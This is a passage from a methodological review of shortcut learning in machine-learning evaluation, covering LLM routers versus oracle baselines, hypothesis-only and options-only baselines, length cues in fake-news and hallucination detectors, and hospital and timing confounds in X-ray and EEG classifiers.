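| Random choice | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Single best, in hindsight | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Dataset oracle | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Per-query oracle | 91.64 | 85.66 |

Among the small models, the best router gained 3.93 points over the single best model and the dataset oracle gained 5.09, so the router achieved 77% of the oracle's gain. Among the larger models, the best router achieved 82%. The routers achieved only 17% of the per-query oracle's gain among the small models and 13% among the larger ones.

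Li and colleagues suggest that much of routers' gains may come from "coarse-grained domain structure", such as the difference between maths and programming. The design of the best router, Avengers, fits this explanation. It sorts the training queries into 64 clusters with similar embeddings and looks up which models do best in each cluster, much like a lookup table of datasets. Replacing its embedding model with much weaker ones lowered its score among the small models only from 71.94 to 71.03 or 70.43, presumably because even a weak embedding can tell maths from programming.

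A router that scores close to the dataset oracle may do more than recognise datasets. It could choose models badly for some datasets and make up for this with good choices within others. Avengers beat the dataset oracle on several datasets, including KORBench, a set of logic puzzles (61.49 against 58.27), and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions (57.55 against 54.51). But a router could make such gains by recognising types of query, without assessing each query individually, because some datasets contain several types. BBH, where Avengers was 1.2 points ahead, is a collection of 23 different tasks.

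At least one apparent gain looks like an artefact. On ArenaHard, a dataset that tests how well models follow instructions, the cheapest setting of the router GraphRouter scored 85.07, above the dataset oracle's 77.17. But this setting's costs and its scores on the other nine datasets are almost the same as those of a single model, Qwen3-235B, which scored only 74.20 on ArenaHard. The most likely explanation is a difference in scoring.

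The dataset oracle also has an unfair advantage because it chooses models by their test scores. A lookup table that chose them by their scores on the training data would be a fairer comparison and would probably score slightly lower.

### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that only 0.22 percentage points of average accuracy separated first place from fifth. Nearest-neighbour lookup came first or second on four of the benchmarks and was 0.02 points behind the leaders on the other. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the per-query oracle.

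A shortage of training data explains little of this. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, used a larger embedding model and fine-tuned it for routing. These changes together raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average. Nearest-neighbour lookup matched the routers' average accuracy using the same data and the larger embedding model, without fine-tuning.

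Probably no router could close all of the remaining gap, because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues checked for luck by collecting ten answers per model and using the majority verdict, which lowered the oracle's score only from 82.7% to 81.7% on their own benchmark. A model that consistently guesses the same option and happens to be right would still count as correct, though, because the majority verdict only removes luck that varies from one answer to the next.

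Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers mostly learning which models are good overall. Their evidence comes from hard queries, which they define as those that at most three models (or 30% in larger pools) answer correctly. Across these queries, the correct answers come from many different models, but the routers chose the strongest models about as often as for other queries. Hard queries made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

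This evidence is weaker than it looks. Selecting queries that most models get wrong also selects queries on which the strongest model tends to fail, so any router that relies on averages will do badly on them, even if it uses a separate average for each domain.

### Good overall, or good at this type of query?

A router that had learned only global averages would choose the same model for every query, and would score exactly as well as that model. The best router in LLMRouterBench beat the best single model by 3.93 points, so it must have learned more than global averages. Recognising the type of query would produce such a gain whenever different models lead on different types.

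The benefit of routing seems to differ between the benchmarks Lu and colleagues used. On RouterBench, the best method averaged 80.39%. Two weaker routers scored exactly 80.27% with several embedding models, probably because they sent every query to the same model. If so, the best method gained only 0.12 points by choosing between models. On EmbedLLM, which has 112 candidate models, the per-query oracle scored about 37 points above the single best model but only about 30 above the best router, so routing gained more than six points. The answer may therefore depend on the candidate models. When one model is best at nearly everything, a router that recognises the domain should make nearly the same choices as one that uses only global averages.

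Lu and colleagues also scored 12 routers within separate domains of their own benchmark. In the four domains with at least 100 queries, the top five routers were within 1.22 points of each other, and the best was 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle. Mixing domains therefore did not cause the plateau, but both explanations predict this result. It would help to compare the routers with the best single model in each domain, because a router could match that model using only the query's domain but would need finer information to beat it.

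Shihab and colleagues made this comparison on four datasets, using eight small models. The strongest router beat the best single model on each dataset by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between that model and the per-query oracle. Each dataset had only 200 or 300 questions, so these gains amount to three to eight questions. After allowing for the number of models and routers compared, the 95% intervals could not rule out a gain of zero or of 12 points. One of the datasets, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, so a router could gain there by recognising the subject.

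### When recognising the domain is useful

Routers that recognise only the domain can still be useful. If users' queries come from the same domains as the benchmark, and the same models lead in those domains, the domain is a core feature and not a shortcut. Using it can save money. The best router in LLMRouterBench could match GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. A company with a steady stream of similar requests could fairly test a router on an instance-wise split of its own queries.

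The defence is weaker for public benchmarks, because two datasets from the same domain can favour different models. LLMRouterBench includes two sets of programming problems, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Qwen-Coder, a small model specialised in programming, solved 76% of the MBPP problems and 28% of those in LiveCodeBench, while the general model Qwen3-8B solved 55% and 68%. Knowing that a query is about programming is therefore not enough to choose between the two models. A router has to recognise the dataset, or a property such as difficulty that differs between the datasets. Recognising difficulty would be useful with real users, but recognising how a dataset phrases its questions would not.

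Some of these differences may not reflect ability. Another small model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, solved 65% of the LiveCodeBench problems but only 25% of those in HumanEval, which are generally much easier. The scoring software may have failed to extract the model's code from the longer response. If so, a router could raise its score by avoiding this model on queries that look like HumanEval, but that would not help a user who can read the response.

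Nearest-neighbour routers seem sensitive to wording. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) compared the model chosen for a query with the model chosen for altered versions of it. When the candidates were specialists, nearest-neighbour routers were at their most accurate, but their choices were least stable. A language model prompted to route queries made stable choices.

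### Results on benchmarks withheld from training

In *ICL-Router*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained routers on five datasets to choose among eight small models, and also tested them on five other datasets. The table again gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method of selection | New queries from the training datasets | Withheld datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single best, in hindsight | 69.10 | 59.77 |
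| MODEL-SAT | 71.71 | 62.99 |
| RouterDC | 72.32 | 63.13 |
| EmbedLLM | 74.16 | 62.82 |
| ICL-Router | 76.30 | 66.47 |
| Dataset oracle | 73.19 | 65.68 |

All four routers beat the single best model on the withheld datasets, so they had learned something that carries over to new datasets. But each withheld dataset resembles one used in training. For example, AIME and OlympiadBench both contain competition maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP both contain short programming tasks.

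The published scores allow a rough estimate of how well a router could do using only this resemblance. For AIME, it would use the model that did best on OlympiadBench, and for HumanEval the one that did best on MBPP. For the two withheld collections of exam-style questions, it would use the best model on MMLU-Pro, and for the logic puzzles in KORBench, the best model on one of the two logic datasets used in training. This router would average 62.7% or 63.7%, depending on the logic dataset. MODEL-SAT, RouterDC and EmbedLLM all scored about the same, so recognising the type of query is enough to achieve their results on the withheld datasets.

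ICL-Router did better than this lookup and also beat the dataset oracle. Wang and colleagues argue from its results on the training datasets that it matches models to individual queries rather than relying only on the domain. Its largest gains over the dataset oracle on those datasets were 8.7 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 disciplines, and 4.9 on BBH, which covers 23 tasks. On OlympiadBench, where all the questions were about maths, it scored slightly below the best single model. This pattern suggests that the router distinguishes types of query more finely than by dataset, though its smaller gains on LogicBench and MBPP mean it may also have learned something beyond type.

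Other results on new datasets are less favourable. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model outside the training distribution when cost didn't matter. According to the paper, the opportunities to beat that model may depend partly on chance variation in the models' answers, since each model answered each query only once.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

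To find out what a router has learned, researchers could test the same router on new queries from known datasets, on new datasets from known domains, and on entirely new domains. The explanations predict different results:

| What the router has learned | New queries, known dataset | New dataset, known domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is best overall | Equal to the single best | Equal to the single best | Equal to the single best |
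| Which model is best in each domain | Above the single best, but not above the dataset's best model | About equal to a lookup by domain | No reliable gain over the single best |
| Which model suits an individual query | Above the dataset's best model | Possibly above the dataset's best model | Possibly above the single best |

The single best model and the lookup by domain should both come from the training data. The pool also needs models that lead in different domains, or the first two rows would give the same result.

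*SeLMRoute* (2026) comes close to this design by holding out one dataset at a time and then all the datasets in a domain. Accuracy fell on new datasets and fell further on new domains. A router that had learned only global averages should lose little in either test, because removing a few datasets rarely changes which model is best overall. The results therefore favour the domain explanation, although the router's gain over the single best model in each test would be stronger evidence than its accuracy.

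Testing whether a router learns more than the type of query requires datasets with only one type of question each, and many more questions than Shihab and colleagues used. Suppose that on 10% of a dataset's questions, either the router or the dataset's best model is right and the other is wrong. With 300 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.1/300), or 1.8 percentage points, if the two are about equally accurate. That is about as large as the gains Shihab and colleagues found. With 5,000 questions, it would be 0.45 points, small enough to detect a real gain of two points.

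## Which benchmarks can be answered from part of the input?

A *partial-input baseline* is a predictor that isn't given the part of the input its task should require. The algorithm selector that had only a function's name and the translation metric that had only the source sentence are both examples. If such a predictor scores above chance on held-out instances, the benchmark rewards something other than using the missing part.

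Suppose each item in a benchmark consists of a photograph of a cat and a question about whether the cat is asleep, and always answering "yes" would score 60%. A model given only the questions might score 85%, because the answer is almost always "yes" when the question mentions a sofa. A model that also sees the photographs could get 85% from the wording alone, so that score would not show that it can recognise a sleeping cat.

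### Language inference without the premise

The best-known examples come from natural language inference. Each instance has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide, because a sentence like "a man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others.

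Two research groups trained classifiers that were given only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text. Their classifier got 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs right, while always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) scored higher than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one of these, their model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model that used both sentences was 80.6%.

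SNLI's hypotheses came from crowd workers, who read a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. Many seem to have found quick ways to do this. For a true sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a reason or an adjective missing from the caption. For a contradiction, they used words such as "nobody", or wrote that someone active was sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns *annotation artefacts*. The instructions probably encouraged these patterns. In the workers' example, two dogs running through a field became animals outdoors (true), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and pets on a couch (contradiction).

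Hypothesis length is another cue. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove these patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same cues, in a more regular form.

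### Does a model with the full input use the same cue?

A high partial-input score shows that a model given the full input could score well while ignoring part of it, but not that it does so. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test pairs into an "easy" set that their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and a "hard" set that it had mislabelled. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy set and 72.7% on the hard one. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts, but the best model probably also uses the premise much of the time, since it got 72.7% of the hard set right and the hypothesis-only classifier got none of it right.

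In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly. They took pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, most likely because of artefacts, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field and the new one puts her in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises and get the new one wrong.

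RoBERTa, a language model trained on SNLI in the usual way, got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten pairs right for five of the six possible changes of label. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it got only 42%. It had learned to use the premise despite the artefacts in its training data, though these may sometimes have outweighed the premise.

This result does not hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and finds that some models do rely on partial-input cues. Reliance also depends on the model. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that figure describes the data, not whether a model relies on the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested reliance by removing cues from examples without changing their meaning and checking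 whether a model's predictions shifted. Of two models trained on MultiNLI, one depended on nine of ten cues and the other on six.

A low partial-input score is also hard to interpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out that a cue can depend on both parts of the input. Suppose half of all premises and half of all hypotheses end with a full stop, and the label is "entailment" exactly when both sentences have one or neither does. Neither sentence alone would help predict the label, but a model could score 100% by comparing their punctuation. Feng and colleagues found such patterns in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model given some trivial patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard.

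Even a difficult benchmark can be partly answerable from incomplete input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a much harder dataset, collected in three rounds. On the second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only the hypothesis. On the third, it scored 43.0% and 41.5%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so a model could have gained most of its small advantage over guessing without using the premise.

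### Training on the test set

SNLI has a large training set, which makes it easy to train a hypothesis-only classifier. Most benchmarks for models that combine images and text contain only test questions, so their designers usually run a blind test instead, in which an existing model answers the questions without the images. This test measures what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the questions.

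In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing a benchmark before release. They divide its questions at random into five parts. They train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers from four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is scored with a model that did not train on it. The improvement over the same model's score before training measures how much it learned from the other questions.

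The table shows scores out of 100. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
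| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which had the largest gains, use questions built from templates. VSI-Bench's questions are about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one. Brown and colleagues call these patterns *statistical shortcuts*, because a model can learn them from the benchmark's own questions and answers.

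MMStar consists of questions chosen to require the image. Before training, the model without visual input scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so a blind test would not have distinguished them. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on that part of VSI-Bench.

MMMU has a different weakness. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training on other MMMU questions hardly helped Qwen2-7B. (Its plain accuracy rose 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar.) Brown and colleagues attribute most of this success without images to *knowledge-based shortcuts*, which come from what a model learned before it saw the benchmark. A model might likewise answer a question about a refrigerator's height from what it knows about refrigerators.

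Knowledge of the world and patterns in a benchmark can overlap. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, a simple predictor that relied almost entirely on each category's average size scored 61.4, about double the result of a baseline that used only answer frequencies. The benchmark's dishwashers average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could learn this size from the benchmark or know it already, and the knowledge would still be useful in a real kitchen. So it isn't strictly a shortcut feature, but a question that can be answered with it doesn't test whether a model can measure an object in a video. Answering "2" is less likely to work elsewhere, because its success depends on which rooms and objects the designers chose.

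The random division into five parts is an instance-wise split, which can put questions about the same room in different parts. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so recognising rooms explains little of the gain.

Models can learn these regularities without seeing the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. Because the model gained 18.8 points from the text alone, a developer who saw only the 20.4-point gain with video might credit too much of it to better spatial understanding.

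The audit's scores do not estimate how much existing models exploit the cues, because the audit gives its text-only model the correct answers to most of the benchmark, which a model under evaluation should never have. The results also vary somewhat between runs, with the gain on CV-Bench ranging from about 13 to 18 points. A small gain, like a failed hypothesis-only baseline, doesn't rule out cues that a stronger model would find.

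### Does removing the exploitable questions help?

The audit also gives every question a bias score, which is its score in the round when it was in the test data. A high bias score suggests that the question can be answered from the text alone. The designer can then rewrite or remove the question, or balance the answers.

Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question in VSI-Bench and used them to remove 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, mostly those with predictable answers. On the remaining questions, a video model trained on similar questions scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1.

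Removing questions that are easy to answer blind should lower the blind score, so the gap between the blind and full-input scores is more informative. That gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but stayed at 12.4 on average when Brown and colleagues removed the same number of questions at random. Removing as many questions automatically, using bias scores from a simpler predictor, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7. The improvement varied across the seven models. The two with the highest original blind scores had the largest increases, and for four of the others the gap changed by less than one point.

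Deleting questions can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The remaining examples with "no" would then all be neutral or entailments, so the word would become a cue for those labels. The automatic method addresses this by removing questions in batches and recalculating the bias scores after each batch. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the language-model audit on their hand-filtered version. Their filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

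There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. When the language model and the simpler predictor each selected 200 questions from VSI-Bench, only about 19 were on both lists. Rebalancing the answers, for instance by adding rooms with one, three or four chairs, would avoid some of these problems but would require new data.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a more extreme test, in which a model sees the options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its test set and tested on the other half.

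Benchmarks with more options are harder to guess, so raw accuracies are difficult to compare. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, the share it knows is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The last column applies this formula to their results. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
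| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

Some cues are obvious. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option is much longer than the others. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0" and the nine wrong ones all end in "J/K".

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, bringing the total from four to ten. This made guessing less effective, but the share of questions that the model could answer from the options alone rose from 19% to 34%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse, which would fit the results for GPT-4's hypotheses.

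GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. When shown only the options, models without special training scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a trained model scored higher. As with MMStar and VSI-Bench, testing models without special training was not enough to show whether the correction had made the answers harder to predict from part of the input.

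The figure for MMMU-Pro may be too high. That benchmark contains each question twice, once as text and once inside an image, and Chandak and colleagues combined the two forms. If their random split put one form in the training half and the other in the test half, the model could have memorized the answer during training.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that models choose by length or units when they can also read the question. Their alternative, answer matching, rules this out by not showing the model any options. A second model then checks whether the first model's answer matches the reference answer. On maths problems whose answers can be checked automatically, they measured how well each scoring method agreed with the true result, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a small model as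 the checker, and multiple choice reached 0.26. Most errors in multiple-choice scoring gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer itself.

Many questions can't be answered without their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Human reviewers kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after excluding those that were too vague or had several right answers. Answer matching also can't remove cues in the question or in the distribution of answers. For example, VSI-Bench's counting questions have no options, but "2" is right more than half the time.

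### Length and style in news articles

Length can be a cue in whole documents as well as in single sentences. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, examined a collection of Urdu news articles in which the fake ones average 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on this collection had an F1 score of 0.929 on held-out articles. On a second Urdu collection, where both kinds average 160 to 170 words, the same model labelled 99.7% of articles as fake, although half were real.

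Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. Differences in topic or style between the collections could also explain the result. To test whether length was responsible, Haroon cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words and trained again. The F1 score barely changed, at 0.922. This doesn't settle the question, because a 35-word real article is still shorter than a fake one cut to 50. Training a classifier on word count alone would directly measure how well length predicts the label.

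Haroon's results on sarcasm suggest that a difference in length need not matter much. Sarcastic posts in a forum collection average 42 words, and the others average 56. Tweets average only 14, so a model that had learned "short means sarcastic" from the forum should have labelled nearly every tweet as sarcastic. But a model trained on the forum posts scored 0.642 on tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets. The paper describes the reverse test, from tweets to forum posts, both as a collapse and as incomplete, so it is not good evidence. Length would be unlikely to explain a collapse anyway, since sarcastic and sincere tweets have almost the same average length.

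In the news collection that Verma audited, where all the real articles came from one agency, style was a much stronger cue than length. A classifier that read only the headlines reached an F1 score of 0.927. One that read whole articles still reached 0.926 after Verma removed the 1,000 most informative words. The removed words included weekday names and "said", which were signs of real articles, and "video" and "featured image", which were signs of fake ones. Even a whole-article classifier is in a sense a partial-input baseline, because a story's truth usually depends on facts outside it.

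### Answer length and hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector predicts whether a language model's answer is false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several detectors with simple measures of length. The answers come from two small models, Llama and Mistral, responding to three sets of factual questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

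| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words are) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much their internal representations differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length of repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

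Length came close to the established detectors and beat some of them, but semantic entropy did better than all three length measures for both models. The best length measure differed between the models, so someone choosing one in advance would not have known which to use. Some established detectors may themselves be measuring length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

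Many earlier evaluations of these detectors gave length an extra advantage through their labels. They marked an answer as false if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The score is the F1 of the two:

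2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

The correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is a full sentence. A detector that flags long answers will match such labels even if it cannot recognise a falsehood.

When the researchers replaced these labels with the judge's, perplexity's AUC for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and Eigenscore's fell from 0.873 to 0.669. The paper reports the first drop as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, it is 31%.

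Answer length still predicted errors under the judge's labels, because the false answers tended to be longer. Part of this may come from counting refusals as hallucinations, since a polite refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. If the rest reflects how these models write when they are wrong, length is a legitimate cue for a detector used on the same models and the same kind of question. It would be a poor cue when users ask for detailed explanations, because correct answers would be long too.

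## Where did models recognise the source of the data instead of the target?

Researchers often collect the instances of each class separately. The X-rays of sick patients might come mostly from one hospital and those of healthy people from another. Equipment, staff and dates leave traces in the data, so a model that recognises where an instance came from can predict its label. A random split doesn't expose this, because the test data then has the same link between source and label.

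Records from the same source also form a group, which is easy to overlook. A researcher can keep each patient's records on one side of the split and still have data from the same hospitals on both sides.

### Pneumonia and the name of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). No patient from either institution was in both the training and the test data. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

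At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling criteria were also looser for Mount Sinai, where a case counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Consider a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Counting ties as half, its score is

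AUC = (share of positives from Mount Sinai + share of negatives from the NIH) / 2

In the full dataset these shares are 91% and 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set, and it scored 0.861.

The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean that it did worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. The pooled score of 0.931 was higher because about three quarters of the pairs used to compute it compared X-rays from different hospitals. Pooling inflated the scores of translation metrics in the same way.

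A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the link between hospital and disease changes what a network learns. Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the institutions. The second column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each dataset, and the other two columns show the networks' AUCs.

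| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital name alone | Network, same two institutions | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals. All four unbalanced networks did worse than the balanced one on X-rays from Indiana. That decline is less certain than the improvement, because the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

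Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps of the regions it used often highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty.

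Using data from one hospital does not necessarily prevent this either. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

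### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data in which the positive and negative images came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The positives were 408 X-rays that volunteers and researchers gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Networks trained on these data did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain.

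Both classes in the second dataset came from the same region, which should have made shortcuts rarer. But networks trained on it also did well on its held-out images and poorly on the first dataset.

A model can also fail on new data because the task has changed. X-rays in publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap in performance remained, and simpler models had the same gap.

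Heat maps again highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

A test at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there, so some of the networks' performance on the second dataset may not come from signs of disease. Patients' positioning, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it in either one.

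One possible fix is to train a model to ignore a known cue. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and it performed better on data from an outside hospital. The method can't make a model ignore the source itself when all the images from each source have the same label, because the model would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

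Later projects try to find such cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one type of cue. If a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain cues that the detectors don't cover. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* takes a broader approach, with software that summarises a collection and flags images for people to check.

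### Brain recordings that contain a clock

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a widely used experiment, Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 classes, such as pandas and pizzas. They reported that a neural network could identify the class from half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

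Participants saw all 50 photographs of a class in a single 25-second block. EEG signals drift slowly as electrodes shift and people tire, so a recording contains information about when it was made, which in this case reveals the class. The random split put recordings from every block in both the training and the test data.

*Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment with the photographs in random order. The table gives its main results for the 40 classes.

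| Data and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original data and split | 93.7% |
| Original data, slow changes filtered out | 30% to 32% |
| Original data, one person held out at a time | About 3% |
| New data in random order, correct labels | At most 3.4% |
| New data in random order, one arbitrary label per block | Up to 100% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that classifiers recognised the block instead of the image class. Each block now contained photographs of many classes and the label identified only the block, yet classifiers still predicted it almost perfectly. Another clue is that classifiers reached 92.9% accuracy on the original data using a reading from a single millisecond, although the brain takes much longer than that to process an image.

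Testing on a held-out person gives weaker evidence, because EEG signals differ so much between people that even a sound method might fail. The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, adds a better test. Li and colleagues recorded one person in several runs, then trained on one run and tested on another. Accuracy fell to chance when the classes came in a different order in the two runs. When the order was the same, accuracy on the unfiltered data fell sharply but stayed above chance, as it would if the classifier were using the time since the start of the experiment.

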